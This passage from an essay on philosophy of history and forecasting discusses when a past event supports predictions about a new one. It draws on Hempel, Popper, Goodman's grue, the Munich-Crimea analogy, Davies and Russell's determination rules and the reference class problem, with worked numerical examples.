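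Or the defender could make the law more specific, by adding Louis's wars, his treatment of the Protestants and the cost of his court. If the defender keeps adding details, the law eventually covers only rulers who pursued exactly Louis's policies in exactly his circumstances. Nobody can then find a counterexample, because Louis is the only known case.

A defender can answer that such a law is still general in form, since it implies what would happen under another such ruler, but this does not help a forecaster much, because the only evidence for the law is the case it was built from. A better answer is to accept laws that hold usually rather than always. Dray objected that if *C* is usually followed by *E*, this does not explain why *E* followed on a particular occasion, since the law would have been equally true if *E* had not followed. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical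 Explanation*, added an inductive kind of explanation to the deductive one. Whether or not this answers Dray's objection to explanation, the objection has less force against prediction, because if harmful rulers usually become unpopular, that is a reason to expect the next one to become unpopular too.

*Hempel after 70 years* (2012) describes the decades of debate that Hempel started as fruitless. But the exchange with Dray is useful to anyone who wants to forecast from past events, because it shows that a law describing events too coarsely rules out almost nothing, while one describing them too finely has no other cases to test it on.

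Karl Popper, who had proposed an account of explanation similar to Hempel's, still denied that historians could discover laws of historical development. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he distinguished laws, under which a result follows whenever certain conditions hold, from trends, which are facts about one period. A country's population may grow for two centuries, for example, but that trend can reverse within a decade if the conditions behind it change. Popper accepted that history sometimes repeats itself in certain respects. But the circumstances of two similar events may differ greatly, so nobody should assume that the second will continue to follow the first.

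One can reply that some trends last for good reasons. Popper agreed that laws and stated conditions can explain a trend, but he objected to forgetting the conditions. Polybius's theory seems more plausible when its conditions are stated. His claim that aristocracy always becomes oligarchy is doubtful, but he could have said that it does so if the rulers' children inherit power without ever having lived under anyone else's rule. This version implies that an aristocracy without inherited office might last longer, which a historian could check.

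### The ladder of abstraction

The political scientist Giovanni Sartori described the same trade-off in "Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics" (1970). He pictured concepts on a ladder. Dropping a defining property moves a concept up, so that it applies to more cases but describes each in less detail, and adding a property moves it down.

Sweden invaded Russia from the west in 1708, as did Napoleon in 1812, Germany and Austria-Hungary in the First World War, and Hitler in 1941.

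| Defining properties | Which of the four fit |
|---|---|
| invasion from the west | 1708, 1812, 1914–18, 1941 |
| … in which the army advanced on Moscow | 1708, 1812, 1941 |
| … and which began in June | 1812, 1941 |
| … and which used tanks | 1941 |

The invaders lost three of these campaigns. In the First World War, Russia made peace in 1918 and gave up a great deal of territory. So at the top of the ladder three of the four invasions failed, and on every lower rung all of them did. The record looks more convincing further down, but only because it contains fewer cases. (How to choose the class from which to take such a frequency is a separate problem.)

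Sartori worried mainly about *conceptual stretching*, which is applying a concept to new cases without admitting that it has lost some of its properties. Suppose a commentator calls a long desert war "another invasion of Russia". The comparison may be useful if it means that the invader's supply lines are too long. But it leaves out the Russian winter, so it can't support predictions that depend on the winter.

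The ladder does not order every pair of definitions. "Invasions that began in June" and "invasions by more than half a million men" are both narrower than "invasions", but neither is above the other. Dropping a property from a definition adds no cases if every known case has that property. In a 1993 article, David Collier and James Mahon pointed out that some concepts have no property that all their cases share, like Goodman's three discs. Such a concept may still be useful for describing the past, but anyone who forecasts from it needs to say which properties the new case has, because cases with the same name can have different properties.

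### Counting crises with a threshold

Classifying events by a property that comes in degrees, such as inflation, requires a threshold. In *This Time Is Different* (2009), a history of eight centuries of financial crises, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff count a year as part of an inflation crisis if prices rise by 20 per cent or more. They look separately at inflation above 40 per cent. For currencies, their threshold is an annual fall of 15 per cent or more against the US dollar or another anchor currency.

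Suppose a country's inflation over twelve years is 6, 14, 25, 48, 33, 61, 28, 17, 13, 44, 26 and 9 per cent, and consecutive years at or above the threshold count as one crisis. Only the second and third rows below use Reinhart and Rogoff's figures.

| Threshold | Years in crisis | Separate crises | Repetitions of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 per cent | 7 | 2 | 1 |
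| 40 per cent | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 50 per cent | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As the threshold rises, the number of crisis years can only fall or stay the same, as one would expect of a finer grain, but the number of separate crises rises from one to three before it falls again. At 20 per cent, the third to seventh years are one long crisis. At 40 per cent, the fifth year no longer qualifies, so the same stretch contains two short crises. A stricter threshold can therefore divide one event into several, and two historians using the same figures may disagree about whether this country had repeated inflation crises or only one.

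Other details of the definition also affect how many crashes are counted. Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose, whose work on currency crashes Reinhart and Rogoff adapted, required a fall of at least 25 per cent that was also at least 10 percentage points larger than the previous year's. If a currency falls by 5 per cent one year and by 30 per cent in each of the next three, all three of those years meet Reinhart and Rogoff's threshold, but only the first counts as a crash under Frankel and Rose's rule.

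A fixed threshold may also mean different things in different periods. Reinhart and Rogoff chose an inflation threshold of 20 per cent partly because 40 per cent would have been too high for the centuries before the First World War, when typical inflation was below 1 per cent a year. Even so, inflation of 20 per cent was far more unusual in 1750 than in 1980. Someone studying how governments respond to a shock might prefer a threshold based on the inflation people were used to, such as ten times the average of the previous twenty years.

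No fact about economies makes 20 per cent the right threshold for an inflation crisis, but a researcher can repeat the count at several thresholds. The exact figure hardly matters if countries usually devalue after a crisis whether the threshold is 15, 20 or 30 per cent, but a pattern that appears only at 20 per cent probably depends too much on the choice of threshold.

### When people remember the last time

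The sociologist and historian William Sewell raised a different objection in "Three Temporalities" (1996). He thought, for example, that Theda Skocpol's comparison of the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions treated them too much like separate trials of one experiment. The Bolsheviks had studied the French Revolution, and the Chinese Communists had both the Russian example and Soviet help. Sewell argued that an important event can change how later events are caused. Popper had made a related argument that the growth of knowledge affects the course of history, and that nobody can predict today what people will not know until tomorrow.

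One revolution can repeat another even if the first helped cause the second, just as an aftershock can repeat an earthquake. But suppose all three revolutions followed a financial crisis of the state. If the second and third happened partly because revolutionaries had learned from an earlier success, the three together provide less evidence that such crises cause revolutions than three independent cases would.

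Specifying one more property of an event often makes it clearer which past cases are comparable. The United States introduced federal deposit insurance in 1933, after bank runs had helped to close thousands of banks. Insured depositors have much less reason to join a run, so the runs of the early 1930s are a poor guide to what depositors will do at a bank where insurance covers nearly everyone, though they remain a better guide to banks where it does not. When depositors rushed to withdraw their money from Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, most of its deposits were above the insured limit. The useful type here is "run on a bank whose deposits are mostly uninsured", which recurred despite the introduction of deposit insurance.

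Sometimes a prediction based on a past event cannot be fixed, because that event removed a condition the prediction depends on. Before September 2001, passengers on a hijacked plane could reasonably expect to survive if they stayed in their seats, and the hijackers of 11 September relied on this. On the fourth plane, passengers learned by telephone what had happened to the others and attacked the hijackers. A later hijacking could repeat the first three in many ways, but anyone who predicts that the same plan would work again is assuming passengers who have never heard of such an attack, and no new case will have them for as long as people remember.

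So it matters how the past affects later events. If it does so through a condition that can come and go, such as whether deposits are insured, *P* can include that condition. Polybius's cycle is like this, because the memory of bad rulers fades and later generations are as inexperienced as earlier ones were. But if each revolution depends on everything revolutionaries learned from the previous ones, the third can be compared only with other third revolutions in the same series, and there are none. This is again Dray's law with a single case, and the claim of repetition no longer supports a forecast.

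Adding a property to the description also leaves fewer cases to compare. If revolutions are divided by whether their leaders had an example to copy, Russia and China fall in one group and France is alone in the other. Whether the division is worthwhile depends on how much difference the example made, which is hard to judge from three cases.

### Four tests for an event type

Researchers should define an event type before sorting the cases. Otherwise they can too easily adjust the definition whenever a case does not fit, as Polybius may have done with Athens and Thebes. They often have to revise a definition after seeing some cases, which is acceptable if they then apply the new version to cases that played no part in the revision.

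A forecaster should also be able to tell whether an event belongs to a type without knowing the outcome to be predicted. "Invasion by an army unprepared for winter" fails this test if historians judge an army unprepared mainly because it froze. They could instead count the winter coats it packed before crossing the border. Reinhart and Rogoff's definition of a banking crisis includes some cases in which a government gives large-scale help to an important bank. That may be fine for studying what happens to output after a crisis, but it would be a bad way to find out how often governments rescue banks, since some cases count as crises because of a rescue.

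A historical law that uses a word of degree is hard to test unless the word has a threshold. Popper thought that a historian who explains the partition of Poland in 1772 by the combined power of its neighbours is relying on the law that if one of two armies about equally well armed and led has a "tremendous superiority in men", the other never wins. If a smaller army wins, a defender of the law can always say that the larger army's superiority was not tremendous. A law that specified "three times as many men" instead might be false, but a historian could find out.

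Finally, two people who apply the definition separately should mostly agree. Simple agreement can be misleading when the type is rare. Suppose that two coders each read about 100 events and each label 10 of them as crises, but only 5 events are on both lists. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither chose, which makes 90 per cent. But two people who each picked 10 events at random would agree on about 82 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

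κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here, half of each coder's crises are missing from the other's list, so a study of "crises" could reach different results depending on who did the coding. The same can happen with AI incidents if coders have to judge what caused them.

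A type can pass all four tests and still be useless for prediction. "Inflation crisis that began in a year ending in 7" has a clear threshold, does not depend on what happened afterwards, and would produce almost no disagreement between coders. But there is no reason to think such crises end differently from others.

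## When a shared property supports a prediction

Germany hosted the Olympic Games two years before it took the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia in 1938. Russia hosted them a month before it annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014. The later event therefore repeated the earlier one in that a recent Olympic host seized territory. This property is easy to check and does not depend on what happened next, but it does not support a prediction about that either.

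A forecaster needs some connection between the shared property *P* and a further property *Q*, the one to be predicted. An argument by analogy has this form:

1. The source case has *P* and *Q*.
2. The target case has *P*.
3. So the target case probably has *Q*.

Davies and Russell wanted computers to draw analogies only when they are justified. *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987) uses two cars to show that an argument's form is not enough to justify an analogy. Bob and John own 1982 Ford Mustangs of the same model with the same engine. If John's car is worth about $3,500, Bob's probably is too. But if John's car is red, that is no reason to think Bob's is. Both arguments have the same form and start from true premises.

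The overall similarity of two cases does not help us tell which properties of one to expect in the other. Suppose someone examines a red robin and finds that its legs are longer than its beak and that its beak has a scratch. She can expect the next red robin to have legs longer than its beak, but not to have a scratch. The two birds are equally similar whichever property she is predicting. *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance* (Davies 1988) points out that no measure of similarity can explain this difference if it ignores *Q*, the property being predicted.

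In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill proposed measuring the strength of an analogy by the share of known properties that two things have in common. If they agree in nine of ten, he thought the probability that they agree in another is 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) objects that the ratio depends on how people count properties, and that the known properties are not a random sample. Which properties people find depends on whether they are looking for similarities to support the analogy or differences to challenge it.

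### Grue

A property that every past case shared may still be useless for prediction, as Goodman's invented word "grue" shows. Something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. The rules "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore both fit all the evidence. But if the next emerald is first examined in 2030, the first rule implies that it will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

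Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words people start with. People who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" would need a date to define "green", just as the users of "matched" would need a longer phrase for "twentieth-century". This weakens the reply that "grue" is suspicious because its definition mentions a date.

Historical patterns sometimes change at a particular date. Suppose that in August 2001 an analyst had studied past hijackings and found that passengers nearly always stayed in their seats. Her evidence would have fitted two rules equally well, one that passengers stay seated and another that they stay seated until 11 September 2001 and fight back from then on. The second rule is odd in the same way as "all emeralds are grue", but it turned out to be closer to the truth, and she could not have discovered this by counting earlier hijackings.

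Goodman's own solution was that people should prefer *entrenched* predicates, meaning those they have often used in past predictions. "Green" is far better entrenched than "grue", so people should choose "all emeralds are green" over "all emeralds are grue" when both fit the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes this as an account of how people in fact choose predicates, not an ultimate justification of their choice. This seriously limits its use in historical forecasting. Politicians have made predictions about "appeasement" for decades, which entrenches the word but does not show that it picks out cases with similar results. Entrenchment also cannot distinguish the robin's long legs from its scratched beak, since people use ordinary words for both.

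### Munich and Crimea

In September 1938, Hitler threatened to invade Czechoslovakia unless it gave up the Sudetenland, a border region with about three million German speakers. Britain and France agreed at a conference in Munich that Germany could have it, and Hitler said it was his last territorial demand in Europe. The following March, German troops occupied Prague. Politicians have cited Munich ever since to argue against giving way in other territorial crises.

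Suppose an analyst at the end of March 2014 compared Russia's annexation of Crimea to Germany's annexation of the Sudetenland. Germany later took more of Czechoslovakia, so the analyst predicted that Russia would probably take more of Ukraine. The predicted property, *Q*, is "goes on to take more of the same neighbour's territory by force or threats".

The properties that the cases are known to share are the *positive analogy*, and the known differences are the *negative analogy*. Both terms go back to John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). The *neutral analogy* consists of properties of the source case that the target case may or may not have. The table lists what an outsider could have known about Crimea in March 2014 and what historians know about Munich.

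| Property | Germany, 1938 | Russia, March 2014 | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| claimed to be protecting its own people across the border | yes | yes | positive |
| met no armed resistance from other powers | yes | yes | positive |
| had recently hosted the Olympic Games | yes | yes | positive |
| got other powers to sign the territory over | yes | no | negative |
| had nuclear weapons | no | yes | negative |
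| gained the neighbour's main border fortifications | yes | no | negative |
| already planned to take more | yes | unknown | neutral |
| went on to take more (*Q*) | yes | unknown | neutral |

The forecast came true. Russia backed armed separatists in eastern Ukraine from that spring and invaded the whole country in February 2022. This does not show the argument was good, because the same forecast would have come true if the analyst had based it on the Olympic Games.

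### What makes a property relevant

Keynes thought that additional cases support a generalisation mainly by differing from one another. *Introduction* (2012), the Cambridge online edition of the chapter that opens his discussion of induction, begins with Hume's remark that no things are more alike than eggs, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same until they have tried many. Hume asked how people could learn from a hundred cases what they could not learn from one, if the hundred were no different from the one. Keynes answered that Hume should have tried eggs in the town and in the country, in January and in June. A few good eggs from different farms and seasons begin to rule out an effect of farm or season, which a hundred good eggs from the same basket cannot do.

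So on Keynes's account, the analyst needs other cases in which a state claimed to be protecting its own people and met no armed resistance from other powers, but which otherwise differ as much as possible from Munich. In one such case, in the late 1930s, Turkey claimed the district of Alexandretta, in French-ruled Syria, on behalf of the Turks who lived there. France gave way, Turkish troops entered in 1938, and Turkey annexed the district the next year as the province of Hatay. It did not seize more of Syria in the years that followed. *Q* therefore does not always follow the two shared properties, and the analyst has to find out what made Germany different from Turkey.

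This is good advice, but she may run out of cases before she finds the answer, because she cannot create more territorial crises to test, as Hume could have tested more eggs. Keynes also tried to explain why shared properties should raise the probability of *Q*, by assuming that the properties of things come from a limited number of independent groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this explanation works only when the two cases have no known differences, which is never true of two crises.

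The philosopher Mary Hesse noticed that problem, and in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966) she paid more attention to how the properties within each case are connected. She used tables like the one above to show *horizontal* relations, which are the similarities and differences between the two cases, and *vertical* relations, which connect the properties of a single case. For Hesse, the vertical relations in the source must be causal, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target. The known differences also can't include anything essential to the causal relation. For example, physicists once studied heat by comparing it to a fluid, but on Hesse's view they had to give up the analogy when they discovered that heat is not conserved.

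Hesse's conditions exclude the Olympic Games, but they also require the analyst to say why Germany took Prague. There are at least three possible answers, and each makes a different row of the table important:

- Munich may have taught Hitler that Britain and France would not fight. Other powers did not fight over Crimea either, but they refused to recognise the annexation, and some imposed sanctions. She would have to judge whether Russia's government would draw the same lesson.
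- Czechoslovakia may have become too weak to resist once it lost its border fortifications. Ukraine lost no such fortifications with Crimea, so this is an essential difference and the analogy fails.
- Hitler may have intended to take the rest of the country anyway. He had ordered his army in May 1938 to prepare to destroy Czechoslovakia. In that case the relevant property is one that nobody outside the Russian government could check in March 2014.

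All three could be partly true, so the analyst may need to know how much each contributed. Hesse tells her what to investigate but not how to settle a dispute about causes. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton complains that Hesse listed several competing theories of causation without saying which to use.

Requiring a known cause may also be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. He knew that points attract electricity, so he suggested that they might attract lightning too. He had no causal theory connecting this property with the other twelve, but his argument was still a good reason to run the experiment he proposed.

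The philosopher Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) allows for arguments like Franklin's. Bartha sets two conditions. First, the source case must have a clear *prior association* between *P* and *Q*, which may be a causal link, a correlation, an explanation or a mathematical proof. Second, the association must have *potential for generalisation*, meaning that no known difference would stop it from holding in the target. He imagines an advocate who must state the association and a critic who looks for such a difference. Many of his arguments aim to show only that a conclusion is plausible enough to investigate, not that it has any particular probability.

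On this view, whether a difference matters depends on the association, and some differences make the argument stronger. Scientists have found microbes living in frozen Antarctic lakes and argued that Mars may therefore have had life. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago than it is now. This makes ancient Mars less like Antarctica than present-day Mars is, but a better candidate for life, because cold makes life harder. Similarly, Germany occupied Prague even though Britain and France had promised to guarantee Czechoslovakia's new borders. If a later victim has no such promise, its situation differs from Czechoslovakia's after Munich in a way that makes another seizure more likely.

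An advocate of the Munich analogy might say that Hitler expected no resistance in 1939 because he had met none in 1938. A critic could reply that sanctions are a form of resistance. If neither knows whether sanctions would deter Russia, Bartha's conditions may be met, and governments have a reason to investigate and perhaps to prepare for a further attack, but not yet a reason to call one probable.

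Norton denies that any general conditions can separate good analogies from bad ones. He thinks each good inference depends on a particular fact about the cases, which he calls the *fact of analogy*. For example, Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. The points grew and then joined the bright part, much as sunlight on Earth reaches mountain tops before it spreads to the plains. The fact of analogy is that the dark patches are shadows made by straight rays of sunlight. Given this fact, Galileo could use geometry to infer that the points were high ground, and he calculated that the highest was about four miles high. The Earth was only a convenient illustration. Norton says Galileo could just as well have mentioned a person's face turning toward a lantern, where the nose lights up first.

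Engineers also test analogies by taking measurements instead of weighing similarities against differences. In the Reynolds analogy, they assume a fluid moving through a tube loses heat to the walls by the same process that makes it lose momentum through friction. Measurements have shown this is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow but wrong for liquids.

If Norton is right, the analyst should look for a fact about Russia, such as orders to prepare an attack on other parts of Ukraine. That fact would support her forecast even if the Munich conference had never happened. She could also conjecture that Russia had such plans, but then her forecast would be only as reliable as the conjecture.

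Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that there is no universal formula for analogies but argues that people often discover the fact of analogy only at the end of an inquiry. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought the light from hydrogen might be like the sound of a tuning fork, so they looked for whole-number ratios between its frequencies. They had no separate evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, and the idea turned out to be wrong, but it was reasonable to check. Likewise, Munich could have given someone a reason to look for Russian plans in 2014 before there was any evidence of them. Bartha seems right about what is worth investigating, but to call another attack probable, a forecaster still needs the kind of evidence Norton asks for.

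### When the past case does no work

Aristotle gave an example of an analogical argument about war. To persuade the Athenians not to fight Thebes, a speaker could point out that the Thebans had suffered from their war against the Phocians, which was also a war between neighbours. Aristotle thought the speaker must then assume that fighting neighbours is an evil, from which it follows that Athens should not fight Thebes.

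If the speaker already knows that fighting neighbours is always an evil, he has no need to mention the Phocians. If he does not know it, one bad war does not show that the next will be bad. In general, the past case seems unnecessary if we know a law connecting *P* with *Q*, and seems to prove nothing if we don't.

Davies and Russell stated both sides as requirements. Background knowledge has to justify the conclusion, but it must not be enough to yield the conclusion without the source case. The four accounts deal with this in different ways:

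- Keynes collects varied cases until they support a generalisation, so Munich becomes one piece of evidence among several.
- Hesse needs a reason to think that what caused Germany's next move could also operate in Russia. If that reason is a general law, Munich is no longer needed, and if there is no reason, Munich is only one case.
- Bartha can keep the past case because he often asks it to support only a weaker conclusion, that something is worth investigating.
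- Norton accepts that the past case is often dispensable, as the Earth was for Galileo.

None of these replies shows how a single past case could make a definite forecast certain or nearly certain. But the dilemma leaves out a kind of knowledge between knowing the law and knowing nothing.

### Determination rules

A driver approaching a bridge may know that either every driver has to pay a toll or none does, without knowing which. If she sees the driver in front pay, she knows that she will have to pay too. She could not have known this from her background knowledge alone, or from seeing the payment if tolls varied at random.

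Davies and Russell call this kind of knowledge a *determination rule*. For a property that is either present or absent, the rule is:

(every case with *P* has *Q*) or (no case with *P* has *Q*)

One case with both *P* and *Q* rules out the second half, so every other case with *P* must also have *Q*. When there are more than two possible results, the rule says that any two cases with the same value of *F* also have the same value of *G*:

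if *F*(*x*) = *F*(*y*), then *G*(*x*) = *G*(*y*)

The price of a used car shows how this works. Bob wants to know what he could get for his Mustang, and Davies supposes that he can't work it out. But he does know that a car's make, model, design, engine, condition and year determine its trade-in value. Then he learns that a dealer has offered Sue $3,500 for hers. The argument is:

1. Any two cars alike in those six respects have the same trade-in value.
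2. Bob's car and Sue's car are alike in all six.
3. Sue's car has a trade-in value of $3,500.
4. So Bob's car has a trade-in value of $3,500.

If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true, and Bob could not reach it without the third premise. This also explains why he can't infer his car's colour from Sue's. The manufacturer painted the same model in several colours, so those six respects do not determine colour. Until Bob hears the price of Sue's car, he can't work out the price of his own from anything he knows about it. This is a problem for Norton's suggestion that the past case only draws attention to facts about the target.

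People can know a determination rule long before they have a theory that explains it. Nobody can work out the grammar of Portuguese from other facts about Portugal, but a visitor who expects people of one nationality to share a native language can hear one Portuguese person speak and predict what language the others speak. Davies and Russell admit that this rule has a few exceptions. Belgians, for example, don't all share a native language.

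A similar rule fails for territorial crises. Whether a state goes on to take more of its neighbour's territory does not depend only on whether it claims to be protecting its own people and whether other powers fight. Turkey was like Germany in 1938 in both respects, but it did not go on to take more. So the fact that Russia in 2014 also shared both properties with Germany was not enough to predict that Russia would do what Germany did after Munich.

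The analyst could repair it by adding a third respect, whether the government already plans to take more. This accounts for Germany and may account for Turkey. But she doesn't know Russia's plans, so she can't tell whether Russia matches Germany or Turkey. If she did know them, she would hardly need the comparison with Munich. She could instead add something observable, such as the size of the army, but then she would need a reason to think the new list is complete. Bob has such a reason because dealers price thousands of cars by the same few facts. Governments don't use a standard list of facts to decide whether to invade, and nobody has seen thousands of similar crises.

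The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that determination rules do not justify analogies in general, because supporting the rule can be at least as hard as supporting the original argument. The rules are most useful where an institution treats similar cases alike, as a bridge authority does with cars or a court does when it follows precedent. A forecast that an insurer will pay a claim because it paid an identical one last year has a much better basis than a forecast about Russia based on Munich.

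A weaker rule could still be of some use. In *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988), Davies also described a statistical version of determination, which he called "uniformity". Suppose that 80 per cent of crises of a certain type end the same way, but the analyst has no idea whether that way is *Q* or not *Q*. Two such crises picked at random will match if both end the usual way or both end the unusual way, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. So if she learns that one of them ended in *Q*, the probability that the next will do so rises from 50 to 68 per cent. Under a strict determination rule, it would rise to 100 per cent. If she then learns that a second crisis of the same type, such as Hatay, did not end in *Q*, the probability falls back to 50 per cent.

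## Which class of past cases gives the probability

A figure such as 80 per cent comes from counting past cases, so a forecaster has to decide which cases to count. Suppose that engineers in an imaginary country are about to fill the reservoir behind a new dam, and they want to know how likely it is to leak badly while it fills. The dam is made of earth and stands on limestone. The country's records contain these past cases:

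| Past dams | Number | Bad leaks | Rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| class A: earth dams | 40 | 4 | 10 per cent | 3 to 24 per cent |
| class B: dams on limestone | 10 | 3 | 30 per cent | 7 to 65 per cent |
| both A and B | 2 | 1 | 50 per cent | 1 to 99 per cent |

The engineers choose a *reference class* of similar dams, find the share that leaked, and use that share as the probability that the new dam will leak. Philosophers call the last step *direct inference*. The engineers face the *reference class problem* because the new dam belongs to all three classes and all three rates are correct, but the highest rate is five times the lowest.

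The last column gives a standard range of long-run leak rates reasonably compatible with each count. With only two dams, almost any rate is compatible. The ranges for A and B also overlap, so part of the difference between 10 and 30 per cent may be luck. With larger counts, such as 400 leaks among 4,000 earth dams and 300 among 1,000 limestone dams, luck could hardly explain the difference, but the engineers would still have to choose between the two rates.

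### Venn's consumptive Englishman

The English logician John Venn pointed out in *The logic of chance* (1866) that everything has an indefinite number of properties and therefore belongs to an indefinite number of classes. This causes no conflict when the facts about each class hold without exception. If no consumptive (a person with tuberculosis) lives to forty and no pauper lives to fifty, a consumptive pauper will die before forty. Proportions are harder to combine. In Venn's made-up figures, 99 in 100 men aged thirty survive the year, but only 19 in 20 paupers of that age and one in three consumptives do.

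Venn thought that choosing a class was a mild problem when each class lies inside the next. In his view, people should then prefer the narrower class, because they will be right more often and their errors will be smaller. They should keep narrowing the class until they run out of cases.

He called the problem "aggravated" when the classes cross. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but benefits nine in ten consumptives. These figures do not settle whether a consumptive Englishman should go, because they are compatible with nearly all consumptive English people dying there and with nearly all of them recovering. Similarly, the totals for A and B could still have been 4 in 40 and 3 in 10 if both earth dams on limestone had leaked, or if neither had.

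Venn accepted that nobody can conclude anything about one particular man from such figures, since in his view probability concerns only averages. An insurance office could charge the Englishman by either table and be right on average in the long run. But Venn also noticed that consumptives would declare their illness once they learned that doing so got them better terms, and the people still insured under the English table would then no longer be the mixture it was based on. The engineers have a more basic difficulty, because they have only one dam to fill and so cannot rely on a long-run average.

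### Reichenbach's rule

In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave what became the standard advice, which is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. It is close to Venn's, and it has the same weakness, that someone has to decide how many cases make statistics reliable:

- If the engineers require at least 30 cases, only class A qualifies, and the answer is 10 per cent.
- If they require at least 10, both A and B qualify. Neither lies inside the other, so the rule gives no answer.
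- If they accept 2, the narrowest class is earth dams on limestone, and the answer is 50 per cent.

They cannot avoid this by always choosing the narrowest possible class, because that class contains only the new dam. Its rate is either 0 or 100 per cent, and nobody will know which until the reservoir is full.

When two classes give different probabilities, Reichenbach advised collecting more data on cases that belong to both. Insurers can often do this, but the engineers cannot build twenty more earth dams on limestone to see how many leak. They could look for such dams abroad, though they would then have to decide whether dams built to foreign standards belong in the class.

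Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, argues that a forecaster can often do better than wait. Suppose the engineers know that 4 of 40 earth dams (A) and 3 of 10 limestone dams (B) leaked, but have lost the records showing which dams were in both classes. Thorn pairs every earth dam with every limestone dam, giving 40 × 10 = 400 pairs, and keeps only those in which both dams leaked or neither did. Both leaked in 4 × 3 = 12 pairs, and neither leaked in 36 × 7 = 252. The new dam paired with itself must be a matching pair, because it will either leak or not. Thorn counts the set of matching pairs as more specific than either A or B, so the probability of a leak is 12/264, or about 4.5 per cent.

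This is lower than both of the original rates. Thorn reasons that if each of two properties makes an outcome more likely than not, having both should make it more likely still. The same arithmetic lowers the combined rate when each property goes with a rate below 50 per cent. But if only 2 per cent of all the country's dams leak, rates of 10 and 30 per cent are both well above average, and an earth dam on limestone ought to worry the engineers more than a dam with only one of those properties.

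The philosopher John Pollock proposed a formula that takes the overall rate into account. If *v* and *w* are the rates in the two classes and *u* is the overall rate, the estimated rate for cases in both classes is:

*vw*(1 − *u*) / [*u*(1 − *v* − *w*) + *vw*]

With *v* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.3, this gives 48 per cent if 5 per cent of all dams leak and 70 per cent if 2 per cent do. The result matches Thorn's 4.5 per cent only if half of all dams leak. Pollock meant *u* to be the rate among all objects, and Thorn objects that this rate is usually so small that the answers are absurdly extreme. Using the rate among dams makes more sense, but that means choosing another reference class, "all dams".

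Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng more cautiously conclude only that the probability lies between the two rates, here from 10 to 30 per cent. Even that range may be wrong, since earth and limestone could be far more dangerous together than apart. The two totals don't show this combined effect, so no formula can calculate it from them.

### Other theories of probability

One might blame the problem on the idea that a probability is a frequency in a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that a version of it arises under every leading interpretation of probability:

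- The *classical* interpretation divides the number of favourable possibilities by the number of equally possible ones. "Leaks" and "does not leak" give 1/2, but "leaks through the dam", "leaks through the rock" and "does not leak" give 2/3.
- On the *logical* interpretation, probability is the degree to which evidence supports a statement. That degree can change with the evidence included and the language used to describe it.
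- A *propensity* is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result. Filling an earth dam may have a different tendency from filling an earth dam on limestone.
- For a *subjectivist*, probability is a person's degree of belief. If people should match their beliefs to known frequencies, they need to know which frequencies to match.

Some versions of these theories avoid the reference class problem. A subjectivist, for example, can accept any consistent set of beliefs, so one engineer may be 10 per cent confident of a leak and another 90 per cent. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory theories" because they don't explain why anyone should use probabilities to make decisions. In medicine, Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors treat probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients, partly to avoid problems of this kind. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities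 in the Individual Case*, replied that this misidentifies the issue. A doctor who treats 10 per cent as her own degree of belief still needs a reason for choosing 10 instead of 30.

Hájek proposes treating conditional probability as basic. The probability of a leak can be 10 per cent given an earth dam and 30 per cent given a dam on limestone. These figures do not conflict, because on this view "the probability that the dam will leak" is incomplete until someone adds the condition, just as "it happened again" is incomplete until someone specifies the property *P*.

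Textbooks usually define conditional probability the other way round, as a ratio of two unconditional probabilities:

P(leak | limestone) = P(leak and limestone) / P(limestone)

Hájek (2003) had already argued against this definition. One reason to doubt it is that people can know a conditional probability without having the two unconditional probabilities that are supposed to define it. A fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads if someone tosses it, even if there is no particular probability that anyone will toss it.

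Hájek thinks this dissolves the metaphysical problem of what the dam's one true probability is, because there isn't one. He concedes that it leaves the epistemological problem of which conditional probability to act on. The engineers know that their dam is made of earth and stands on limestone, so they want the probability given both facts, but they have only two past cases from which to estimate it.

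### Borrowing from a larger class

Statisticians often deal with a small class by *shrinkage*, which means moving its rate part of the way towards the rate in a larger class. Suppose that *k* of the *n* cases in the narrow class were bad and the larger class has a rate of *r*. The estimate is:

(*k* + *mr*) / (*n* + *m*)

Here *m* is the weight of the larger class, measured in cases. If *m* is 10, the engineers treat what they know about earth dams in general as if it were ten more earth dams on limestone, of which 10 per cent, or one dam, had leaked. That gives them 2 leaks in 12 cases, or about 17 per cent. If *m* is 2, they have 1.2 leaks in 4 cases, or 30 per cent.

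| Shrink towards | *m* = 10 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| class A (10 per cent) | 17 per cent | 30 per cent |
| class B (30 per cent) | 33 per cent | 40 per cent |

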